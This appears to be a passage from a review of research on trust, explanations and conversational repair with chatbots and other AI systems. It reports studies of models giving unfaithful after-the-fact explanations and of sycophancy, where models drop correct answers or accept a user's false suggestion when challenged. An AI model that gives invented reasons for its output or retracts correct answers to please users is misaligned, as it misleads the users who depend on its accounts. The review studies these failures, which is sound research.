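The loan experiment allows a rough check, because He and colleagues report how often each group's final decisions matched the AI's advice, 70 per cent of which was right. If participants matched right and wrong advice equally often, the formula for appropriate reliance gives their expected accuracy. In the group given no explanations, for example, 74 per cent of decisions matched the advice, so expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 60 per cent.

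| Explanations | Decisions that matched the advice (%) | Expected accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 60 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 86 | 64 | 65 |
| Chat with fixed options | 89 | 66 | 67 |
| Chat with comments on the user's reasons | 85 | 64 | 64 |
| GPT-4 chat | 89 | 66 | 63 |

Accuracy was always within three points of what users would have achieved if they had agreed with the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong. The groups with a dashboard or a simpler chat were slightly more accurate, so this could be due to chance or just to agreeing with the AI more often. Users of the GPT-4 chat agreed with the AI as often as any other group, but their accuracy barely improved.

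He and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on trust as the main route to reliance. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 31 per cent of the time without explanations and 57 or 58 per cent of the time with any of the four kinds of explanation, even though explanations did not significantly change their ratings of its competence. The competence scale may have missed a real change, or people may switch because they have just read a reason to, without thinking more highly of the system.

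He and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust and understanding also relied more on wrong advice. Trust and overreliance were also correlated in the car experiment. But in both studies, adding explanations had no detectable effect on trust in the AI's competence. A designer who sees only the correlation could easily overestimate how much of the overreliance comes from the explanation.

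### From classifiers to chatbots

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested what happens when a language model describes charts of this kind in words. They showed 128 people seven visual explanations of AI predictions, such as a heat map of a possibly defective circuit board. Participants saw each one with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated how well they understood the AI and how much they trusted its prediction.

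The text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained most. In the mediation analysis, almost all of the effect on trust went through felt understanding (0.239 of 0.255 points). Unlike the car experiment, this study showed no sign of two opposing effects. But Truss and colleagues did not measure reliance, so they could not have found a protective effect on what people did.

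They acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism, because they measured understanding rather than manipulating it. The text also did more than describe the charts, because the researchers had asked the model to mention any known improvements in accuracy. Its text about the circuit board included the claim that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. A reader could find this reassuring without understanding the heat map any better.

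Explanations do not always raise trust in language models. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, a mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on trust in these models (*p* = 0.071) or on people's confidence in deciding whether to rely on them.

Evidence on reliance is closer to the results of the loan experiment. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) notes that explanations can increase reliance on language models, as they did with earlier decision aids. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a model. Palod and colleagues' exam experiment is a partial exception, since people who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Explanations therefore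 probably tend to make people follow more of a chatbot's advice too, though not every kind of explanation does.

The coefficients from the car experiment are much less likely to carry over to chatbots. Half of the AI's advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas people will often benefit from following more of the advice of a more accurate chatbot. The protective effect may also be weaker with a chatbot. SHAP calculates its attributions from the model's behaviour, so a mistaken prediction may come with visibly odd reasons, such as a high price based mainly on the car's colour, but a chatbot can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

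Many chatbot users, like the woman with the loan, also have no answer of their own to switch from. If the advice was wrong, she overrelied on it but did not make a harmful switch as Matschak and colleagues define it. An experiment that counts only switches would not count her mistake, or any benefit she got if the advice was good.

Records of real conversations cannot easily fill this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records show what users say next, but little about what they privately believe or later decide. Experiments can isolate the effect of one cue, such as an explanation or a confident tone, but users of a real chatbot encounter many cues at once.

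A conversation also adds answerability, which the car experiment did not measure. Its participants could not ask the AI why it had ignored a car's mileage or object to its reason. A chatbot user can ask for reasons and object to them, and each reply gives her new grounds for judging how competent, transparent and responsible the chatbot is.

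## How explanations break down in conversation

Being able to ask a chatbot for reasons helps a user only if its replies answer her question. The chatbot may misunderstand what she wants to know, repeat itself or give a false reason. How this affects her trust depends on which of these happens and whether she notices.

### Failures of the system and failures of reading

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on explainable AI and sorts failures by where they arise. In this account, an explanation succeeds if the model's output is accurate, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. System failures come from the model or from the method that explains it. User failures occur when the model and the method both work as intended, but the explanation does not suit the user or the user misreads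 it.

| Failure | Example | Judgement at stake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: misleading | The advice is wrong, or the stated reasons did not produce it | Competence, if the user notices | Suggestive |
| System: competing | One explanation tells the woman to keep emergency savings and to spend them all | Transparency | Suggestive |
| System: unstable | Two borrowers with almost identical loans get different reasons | Transparency and competence | Suggestive |
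| System: incompatible | Two explanation methods name different factors as the most important | Transparency | User studies found confusion and lower trust |
| User: mismatched | She asks what would change the advice and gets a list of factors | Transparency | Suggestive |
| User: counterintuitive | A loan officer reads a reason that contradicts her experience | Competence | Experiments found lower confidence in the system |
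| User: biased inference | She takes a long explanation as a sign of a right answer | Competence, often inflated | Experiments found this effect of length |

Bove and colleagues mostly describe effects on trust as a whole, so the third column is an inference from how each failure works. The studies they reviewed mainly cover methods such as SHAP, not chatbots.

Some of these failures occur even when the explanations are faithful to the model. SHAP and LIME, another common method of feature attribution, rest on different assumptions, so they can disagree about the same prediction. A model's behaviour may also change abruptly between two similar cases, and a faithful explanation will change with it. Users who know this can treat the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but others may reject the system or suspect it of unfairness.

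Designers can avoid the confusion by hiding disagreements between explanations, but this also hides information. Some researchers have trained models so that LIME and SHAP agree about them. Bove and colleagues find this surprising because it changes the model to suit methods that are supposed to explain it.

An organisation can also exploit disagreement between explanation methods by choosing whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look acceptable. This threatens accountability because the person affected doesn't get the reasons that would help her contest the decision. The danger follows from how the methods work, but the review gives no figures for how often it happens.

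### Failures between one reply and the next

Most of this research examined explanations one at a time, but other failures can be seen only by looking at what came earlier in the conversation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) illustrates several of these with fictional scenarios that draw on earlier research.

In one scenario, a student called Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, an AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. This is correct, but Kimi struggles to see which term to deal with first, and the explanation does not address that. By the third attempt, the tutor has good evidence that its explanation is not working but repeats it anyway.

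Kimi might still think the tutor is good at algebra and doubt only its ability to teach. The repetition mainly casts doubt on the tutor's answerability, because people expect whoever explains something to help when the explanation does not work. A human tutor would probably ask her what she thought had gone wrong.

In another scenario, an explanation fails because its language does not suit the listener. Margaret, who is 72, uses a health-tracking app that flags a pattern for her to discuss with her doctor. She asks, "What did I say that worried you?" The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91 and that her medication adherence score was 61 per cent. She reads this twice, does not understand it and never mentions it to her doctor.

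The reply also partly answers a different question. Margaret asked what she had said, but only the fatigue figure clearly comes from something she reported. The failure makes the system seem less transparent and leads to underreliance, because she ignores a warning that may have been right. The scenarios make these effects plausible, but they do not show how often the failures happen or how much they reduce trust.

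A chatbot can also contradict its own earlier explanation. In the conversation about the asteroid Perdix, GPT-4 gave several explanations for one wrong number, and the user kept challenging them. Though this is a single conversation, it suggests that shifting explanations weaken answerability. Changing an explanation becomes a problem when the chatbot does not acknowledge the change, because the user cannot tell which explanation to believe. The change itself is not a failure, since a better explanation will often contradict a worse one.

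### Asking Alexa why

Sometimes a user gets one answer and has no useful way to follow it up. Amazon introduced a feature that lets people ask its voice assistant, Alexa, why it behaved as it did. The feature was meant to clear up unexpected behaviour, but it made users more confused and frustrated, according to preliminary results in *User-friendly Explanatory Dialogues* (Alizadeh, Pins and Stevens, 2023). The results come from a three-year project with 33 German households, which used interviews, fieldwork and design workshops.

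In *Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues*, Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues (2024) studied Alexa's explanations of its actions in 19 households over 19 months. When people asked why Alexa had done something, they often got a single answer that did not take the situation into account. Over time they dealt with errors in other ways, such as turning the device off, instead of starting a dialogue about what had gone wrong.

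Suppose Alexa starts playing music during a family argument. If someone asks why and learns only that Alexa heard a request for music, they still do not know which words triggered it or how to prevent it next time. The 2023 paper argues that an explanation should give users information they can interpret and prompt them to act in ways that improve future interactions.

The households' behaviour suggests damage to answerability, because people who switch a device off no longer expect it to explain itself usefully. It is weaker evidence about competence, since people can turn off a speaker that plays music well. The study was small and exploratory, so it cannot separate the effect of poor answers from that of the errors that led people to ask. The two papers share three authors and may draw on some of the same households, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

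The feature they studied predates voice assistants built on language models, which can answer follow-up questions using what the user has just said. These assistants are less likely to leave people with one isolated answer, but their further answers may be no better founded than GPT-4's answers about the asteroid.

### A bank chatbot that does not understand

In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) measured how much trust users lose in a chatbot when it fails to understand a request. They asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks using a fictional bank's chatbot. The chatbot was an older type that matches each message to a list of known requests and gives a prepared reply.

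About half of the participants did tasks that people in a preliminary study had rated as more complex, personal and risky, such as reporting an unknown transaction. The others did simpler ones, such as asking about interest rates on loans. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. When it failed on the unknown transaction, it asked, "Did you mean: make a transaction?" It then asked the participant to rephrase the question and finally gave up.

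After each task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they could depend on, rely on and count on the chatbot for that task. At the end, they answered similar questions about customer service in general. The table shows the averages of these final ratings.

| Task on which the chatbot failed | Trust after riskier tasks | Trust after simpler tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First | 4.3 | 4.4 |
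| Second | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third | 3.3 | 3.7 |

A failure on the first task lowered overall trust by 0.8 or 0.9 points, and one on the last task lowered it by 1.6 or 1.8 points, more than a standard deviation. Følstad and colleagues suggest that the later failure had a larger effect because people may remember a recent failure better, or because they may regain trust as they watch the chatbot succeed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because an earlier failure was both longer ago and followed by more successes.

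The researchers suggest that time alone may restore trust, but half the participants finished in under 12 minutes. A better test would ask participants the final questions again days later, without letting them use the chatbot in between.

Bove and colleagues cite research in which weaknesses that users saw early strongly influenced trust, whereas here early failures did the least damage. The difference may depend on how easily people can recognise later successes. A bank customer can usually tell that a chatbot has understood her request, but someone judging an AI's predictions may be less sure which ones are right, and so may keep interpreting them based on a bad first impression.

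Participants' trust in the chatbot for the failed task fell to between 1.0 and 1.2, almost the bottom of the scale, wherever the failure came. After the next success, their trust in it for the new task averaged between 5.0 and 6.1. Følstad and colleagues call this a bounce-back effect. One failure did not spoil participants' view of the next answer, but nobody asked them to rate the failed task again, so the result does not show that they would have trusted the chatbot with another unknown transaction.

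The riskiness of the tasks had no detectable effect on overall trust (*p* = 0.21), and it did not detectably change the effect of a failure. The paper prints a *p*-value of 0.04 for the second test, but this appears to be a misprint because the accompanying test statistic is far too small for that value. Before they started, participants were less willing to use a chatbot for the riskier tasks. However, no real money was at stake, and one participant felt "relieved it's only an experiment". People who find an unknown transaction in their own account may react more strongly.

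Participants in the experiment clearly became less willing to depend on the chatbot. The results only suggest that this was because they saw it as less competent, since the questions did not measure what they thought it could do. The chatbot also failed to understand requests, and nobody asked it to explain its advice. An explanation that answers the wrong question may feel similar to the user, but it could reduce trust less if the original advice was useful.

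### Hallucinations in everyday use

Chatbots based on language models seldom fail so openly. More often they produce a fluent answer that contains something false. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, about their experience of these errors. All but five used language models, and 68 per cent of the users had noticed a hallucination.

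When participants were asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a minor loss and 31 per cent a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations do not cause blanket mistrust and that people adjust their trust to the context. This fits many of the answers, but about half of the participants trusted language models less than before.

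Thirty-eight per cent of participants always verified what a chatbot told them, 51 per cent did so selectively and 11 per cent never did. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70 to 80 per cent trust when the information had to be correct.

This participant was probably describing how much certainty he or she needed, since a chatbot does not become more accurate when a question is unimportant. It makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would be more serious, but this is not calibration in Lee and See's sense, because people can do it without knowing which answers are likely to be wrong.

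The 49 per cent whose trust did not change are also hard to interpret. Some may have noticed mistakes and forgiven them, some were sceptical from the start, and others may never have noticed a mistake. The survey itself lowered some participants' trust because it included an example of a hallucination. After seeing the example, one participant who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

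People may check less than they report. Some who said they always verified answers also admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey in which only 27 per cent of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. They recruited their own participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and these people may have been unusually careful. The study suggests that people who notice hallucinations doubt a chatbot's competence at particular kinds of task, but it did not observe participants' behaviour.

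### Failures that nobody notices

Eighteen per cent of the users in this survey said they had never experienced a hallucination, and 14 per cent were unsure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A failure that users don't notice does not weaken their judgements of the AI's competence, transparency and accountability, and may even strengthen them.

Mathur and Desai construct an example in which David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors, so it prioritised family-friendly parks. David is satisfied and asks nothing more. The assistant seems to him competent, clear and able to account for itself, but he cannot tell whether these factors shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to make up a plausible reason.

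The scenario is invented, but there is experimental evidence that people miss such failures. In the headline study by Sharma and colleagues, trust ratings for deliberately false explanations were not detectably lower than for others when people saw one response at a time.

If users base their trust on the mistakes they notice, they may trust the less accurate system more. Suppose one chatbot gives 10 wrong explanations in 100 and users notice 8, while another gives 20 and users notice 4. Users see fewer mistakes from the second, even though it is wrong twice as often. A developer could therefore raise trust by making errors harder to spot.

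Ryser and colleagues recommend that users draw on intuition, especially when they cannot verify an answer. Intuition may catch a claim that sounds odd, but it is little help when a wrong claim sounds right, and Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that it can make people too confident. Bove and colleagues want developers to test whether explanations are faithful before they assess anything else. Developers can run this test without users, who would find it hard to do themselves.

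Users may also discover a failure only after the conversation ends. The woman with the loan might learn about the early-repayment fee from her next statement. Until then, the incomplete explanation would not have reduced her trust in the chatbot. If the lender charged no fee, she might never learn that the explanation left anything out.

### When the parties cannot find common ground

A better explanation might have prevented each of these failures. But Truong and colleagues argue that explanation can fail even between rational, honest and willing parties who communicate perfectly and already share some relevant knowledge, because they still have to find what they share before the search stops being worth the time.

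A doctor might ask an engineer about a diagnostic system that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The engineer could compare it to getting several second opinions, which the doctor would understand immediately. But the engineer may not think of this comparison during a short consultation.

In the model, finding a shared concept is worth *B*, and each concept the explainer tries costs *c*. The parties do not know how much they have in common, and each failure makes them expect less. If they start out thinking every amount of overlap equally likely, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. On attempt *t* it is 1/(*t* + 1), so they should continue only while

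*B* / (*t* + 1) > *c*.

If success is worth £10 and each attempt costs £1, the explainer and listener should stop after eight failures. Suppose the explainer knows 100 concepts, including the one that needs explaining. All eight attempts will fail 71 per cent of the time if the listener knows 4 of the others, and about 10 per cent of the time if she knows 24. They can therefore be right to give up even though an explanation exists.

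People who are confident that they have common ground keep trying for longer. An explainer who knows more has more concepts to search, so each attempt is less likely to succeed if the overlap with the listener's concepts stays the same. Truong and colleagues conclude that an AI system's expertise makes it valuable but also harder to explain, and that users may always need to take some of its output on trust.

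The model makes explanation easier than it is in practice, because it assumes that the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long, and that the explainer can move directly from any concept to any other. Relaxing these assumptions would make failure more likely, which supports the argument.

Other assumptions make explanation harder. One is that the explainer learns nothing from a failed attempt except that the overlap may be smaller than expected. In a real conversation, the listener can say what she does know. If her answer to each question showed which half of the remaining concepts contained a shared one, the explainer could find a shared concept among 99 with at most seven questions, even if only one were shared.

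Greater expertise may also bring more common ground. A larger language model may have more concepts to search, but it may also share more of them with its users, because its training text covers most everyday subjects. The conclusion about expertise holds only if this overlap grows too slowly to offset the larger search.

Truong and colleagues also believe that AI systems come close to the model's ideal conditions, because machines have no incentive to withhold information and can put tacit knowledge into words. This is too optimistic, because language models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unfaithful. That makes explanation harder than in the model, but it also makes it riskier to rely on trust instead.

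The larger gap is that a failed explanation does not necessarily create a need for trust. The model has no variable for trust and shows only that a rational search for an explanation can fail. The listener can then reject the advice or check it another way. For example, the woman could ask her lender about fees without understanding how the chatbot reached its recommendation.

Truong and colleagues themselves recommend that AI systems build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, much as people trust calculators because they have always been accurate. Such trust is based on evidence other than explanations. Their argument therefore shows that explanations cannot be the only basis for relying on AI, but not that users must trust a system before they have any evidence about it.

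Even when advice is good, people who take it on trust without understanding it cannot easily adapt it to a new case. But taking advice on trust can give people knowledge that has no connection to what they already know, which they could never acquire if they accepted only what someone could explain to them.

Trust also comes before explanation in a weaker sense, because a listener has to make Garfinkel's assumptions about a speaker before she can treat a reply as an explanation.

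## Repair: who does the work of putting an explanation right

One of Garfinkel's assumptions is that both speakers will help to clear up any trouble. People share this work in a fairly regular way. A chatbot can take part, but the user usually has to notice the trouble, point it out and judge whether the chatbot has fixed it.

### How people repair a conversation

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in detail, use the term "repair" for the ways speakers deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out the basic model in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They preferred "repair" to "correction" because speakers also repair sentences that contain no mistake, as when someone breaks off to search for a name.

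Suppose the woman with the loan discusses both her savings account and her loan with a clerk at her bank, then asks, "Is there a charge on it?" The clerk says, "On what?", and she replies, "On the loan." Her word "it" is the trouble source, the piece of talk that causes the problem. The clerk initiates the repair by asking what she means, and she completes it by answering.

Either person can start a repair and either can finish it:

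| | The woman completes the repair | The clerk completes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The woman initiates it | She adds, "On the loan, I mean" | She can't think of the term "early repayment", and the clerk supplies it |
| The clerk initiates it | The clerk asks, "On what?", and she says, "On the loan" | The clerk says, "You mean on the loan" |

In the recordings, speakers corrected themselves far more often than others corrected them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, meaning a feature of how conversation works, not something speakers wish for. Speakers get the first chance to fix a problem because listeners rarely interrupt and often wait a moment after the speaker has finished. Even then, listeners usually just point to the problem. When a man called Ken mentioned a "waider", his friend asked "Wait-er?" and left Ken to change it to "Waitress". People who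 do supply a correction tend to soften it, for example by adding "I think". Parents correcting children seem to be an exception, perhaps because children are still learning to correct themselves.

Sometimes only the reply reveals a misunderstanding. If the clerk had answered, "Ten pounds a month", the woman would have realised that the clerk meant the savings account, and could have said, "No, I mean the loan." Her question is in first position, the clerk's reply in second and her correction in third. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) explains, following later work by Schegloff, that third-position repair lets a speaker correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. This works only if the reply reveals the misunderstanding. If the clerk had said only, "No, there's no charge", the woman might have repaid the loan and had to pay the fee.

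### Five models and three follow-up questions

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how well five language models take part in repair, using 2,511 answerable maths problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones. In one unanswerable problem, someone puts her crayons in 16 rows of −6, and the model has to work out how many she has. A helpful listener would query such a problem before trying to answer it.

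The researchers continued each conversation in three separate ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its specific answer was correct, or suggested a false answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was not the answer to any of the answerable problems. All three leave the model to correct itself, as the friend's "Wait-er?" left Ken to correct himself.

The table gives percentages. The first two columns of figures cover the models' first answers, and declining to give a number counted as right when the problem was unanswerable. The last two cover only answerable problems, and the ranges span the three follow-ups.

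| Model | Right at first, answerable | Right at first, unanswerable | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 41 | 99.2–99.5 | about 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 42 | 98.0–98.3 | 11.8–23.5 |
| Phi-4 | 97 | 45 | 97.0–99.7 | about 5–10 |
| Mistral-7B | 85 | 40 | 63.1–92.2 | up to 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 95 | 18 | 56.6–69.1 | 62–70 |

GPT-4o rarely changed its answers. It kept almost all its right answers to answerable problems, but also about 72 per cent of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, but kept only 57 per cent of its right ones after "Are you sure?". It had started with many more right answers than wrong ones, so the question did far more harm than good. Mistral kept 92 per cent of its right answers when the follow-up named the answer, but only 64 per cent after a plain "Are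 you sure?".

At first, each model recognised fewer than half of the unanswerable problems. After follow-ups, the DeepSeek model corrected about half of its mistakes on these problems. Claude corrected between 34 and 46 per cent of its mistakes when asked whether it was sure, but only 13 per cent when the user suggested that the answer was 36. It accepted 36 as the answer to 1,127 of the unanswerable problems, or 43 per cent. GPT-4o did not tend to accept the suggestion.

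Explanations sometimes gave the user a chance to start a repair. GPT-4o pointed out that nobody can have −6 crayons in a row, assumed that the problem meant 6, and answered 96. A user who read this could correct the assumption. Claude, by contrast, simply multiplied 16 by −6. Lachenmaier and colleagues estimate that the models noted something wrong in between 42 per cent (Phi-4) and 70 per cent (Claude) of their wrong answers to unanswerable problems. The estimates are rough because the program that classified the answers was only 75 per cent accurate.

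Some of the other figures are also uncertain. Claude got only about 50 answerable problems wrong, so its correction rate could easily have been different. An appendix gives the DeepSeek model's average accuracy on answerable problems after the follow-ups as 37 per cent, but the rates in the main text imply about 62 per cent. The scoring also counted a reply with no final answer as wrong, so some models that appeared to abandon a right answer may just not have restated it.

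### What a retraction tells the user

A user who asks "Are you sure?" often can't tell whether the first answer was right and hopes the reply will help. How much it helps depends on how often the model keeps right answers and how often it keeps wrong ones.

Let *p* be the chance that the first answer was right, *r* the share of right answers the model keeps when questioned, and *w* the share of wrong answers it keeps. If the model sticks to its answer, the chance that the answer was right is

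*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

If the model changes its answer, the chance that the first one was right is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)).

On 1,000 answerable problems like those in the experiment, the DeepSeek model would get 950 right and 50 wrong. When asked "Are you sure?", it would abandon about 412 of the right answers and correct about 33 of the wrong ones. A user who accepted all 445 changes would be replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 93 per cent of cases.

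The table compares this with GPT-4o, using *r* = 0.993 and *w* = 0.72 for GPT-4o, and *r* = 0.566 and *w* = 0.34 for the DeepSeek model. The value 0.34 is based on the assumption that the DeepSeek model kept every wrong answer it did not correct.

| Model and reply | Chance the first answer was right, if typical of the experiment (%) | Chance the first answer was right, if it started at 50% (%) |
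|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o keeps its answer | 98 | 58 |
| GPT-4o changes its answer | 45 | 2 |
| DeepSeek keeps its answer | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek changes its answer | 93 | 40 |

When GPT-4o keeps its answer after being questioned, that is little evidence that the answer is right, because it keeps most of its wrong answers too. When it retracts an answer the user already seriously doubted, the answer was almost certainly wrong. A retraction by the DeepSeek model is much weaker evidence of an error. Both models may apologise in much the same words, so a user who does not know how each model tends to respond cannot use a retraction, or the lack of one, to tell whether the first answer was right.

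The right-hand column probably overstates how informative GPT-4o's retractions are. It is calculated as if the model would keep right answers to hard problems as often as it kept right answers to these mostly easy ones. The 45 per cent figure is also imprecise because it is based on fewer than 40 changed answers.

### Newer models

Several of the models Lachenmaier and colleagues tested are old, but newer ones also differ widely. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then challenged each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

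| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned over half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" but fewer than a quarter when told "You are wrong!". Claude abandoned 7 per cent after the question and 71 per cent after the assertion. In 72 of the 78 cases where GPT-5.2 switched between a right and a wrong answer after "Are you sure?", the first answer was right. For Gemini, this was true in only 2 of 9 cases. A user who learned from Gemini that a retraction usually meant the first answer was wrong would, in most cases, be mistaken in assuming the same of GPT-5.2.

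A model's skill at solving problems does not determine how it responds to doubt. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) showed models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with a message from the student claiming it was wrong. The models differed more in whether they defended the correct solution than in how well they solved the problems themselves.

Models may make bad retractions partly because they have no room to check their answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models on multiple-choice questions and varied how long their replies could be. With a limit of 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent and abandoned 14 per cent, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

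Lee also derives a rule for when questioning helps. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Questioning therefore improves accuracy only if the model's starting accuracy, *a*, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold was 76 per cent and starting accuracy was 66 per cent, so questioning improved its accuracy. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the threshold was about 60 per cent, far below its 95 per cent accuracy on answerable maths problems, so questioning it on those problems would lower accuracy. Users gain most by questioning a model on subjects where it often makes mistakes.

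A model's agreeable wording is a poor sign that it has changed its answer. Another model in Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B, began 80 per cent of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20 per cent of its right answers. All the models in this experiment were much smaller than leading chatbots, which may behave differently.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Models change some answers even when they are only asked again, so the study compared each challenge with a control in which the user did just that. On 240 moral questions, the models that gave way most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that gave way most when a user just disputed the answer, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. A mildly worded opposing opinion also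 had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's own answers had varied than on those it always answered the same way. A retraction is therefore least dependable on uncertain questions, which are the ones people are most likely to need help with.

Six of the models also did arithmetic, which let the researchers distinguish real corrections from giving in to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. It showed new working in 15 per cent of control replies, but in 70 to 91 per cent of replies to most of the polite challenges. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies with new working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any working, and when a user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. New working that the user can check is therefore better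 evidence of a real correction than the retraction itself, though it can also contain mistakes.

### Chatbots that leave repair to the user

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that chatbots can take part in repair without understanding what went wrong, because users supply what the chatbots need to continue. They told GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot assumed without asking that the violin had broken. When the user explained that the bottle had broken, it apologised and described the accident correctly.

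The researchers then tried other wordings. When the user mentioned small pieces of glass without correcting the chatbot, it began giving advice about broken bottles but did not acknowledge its earlier mistake. When the user said that "the other thing broke" and mentioned the glass, the chatbot apologised but said that someone had dropped the bottle, using the glass from the latest message but not the violin from the first.

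People who realise they have misunderstood a sentence can reread it and try another meaning. Pütz and Esposito argue that GPT-3.5 did not do this, and that whether it repaired a misunderstanding depended on how much the user's correction spelled out. They report only one chatbot reply for each wording of the correction, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But in every version the user had to notice the mistake, whether or not the chatbot then interpreted the sentence correctly.

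Noticing a mistake is harder when the user does not know the answer. In the conversation about whether 9791 is prime, the chatbot changed its answer three times before it settled on the right one. It said 9791 was not prime because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. A careful reader could spot this error without knowing which numbers are prime, but someone who had seen only the first few apologies would have had no basis for choosing between the answers. Pütz and Esposito conclude that people need to learn a new way of communicating with chatbots, which includes being critical of plausible text.

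Newer chatbots can ask for clarification, as the bank clerk did, but they often don't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask the user what it means. They ask even less often when they have been given retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous requests. For example, a request for information about senior employees might mean the oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, answered relevant questions and corrected every wrong assumption. The models usually answered straight away. Across three sets of requests, they averaged 0.8 to 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation. Only 19 to 38 per cent of conversations were free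 of wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions.

On general-knowledge questions, telling GPT-5.4 to ask when a request was ambiguous reduced its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. However, the number of times it asked something that it had already asked or the user had already settled rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and conversations became more than twice as long. More detailed instructions, based on a review of earlier mistakes, worked better and raised the share of trouble-free conversations from 32 to 39 per cent.

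The objection to Pütz and Esposito is therefore partly right, since chatbots can share the work of repair if developers or users give them suitable instructions. But the simulated user in Dutta and colleagues' experiment noticed every wrong assumption. A real user might accept a list of the oldest employees without realising that the chatbot had taken "senior" to mean age.

### Repair in everyday work

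People who use chatbots at work often repair answers that contain no mistake. *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* examines 21 transcripts from various jobs. Besides correcting facts, users changed the style of an answer, hinted that something was wrong and reframed the task. The study treats such repair as an ordinary part of working together, not only as a response to failure. This fits the view that a trouble source need not be an error.

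Its taxonomy covers both users and chatbots:

| Part of the repair | Categories |
|---|---|
| What initiates it | Errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and contextualisation |
| How the participants deal with the trouble | Six ways of classifying it, three of specifying it and seven of managing it |
| How the repair proceeds | Incrementally, by grounding or by validating |

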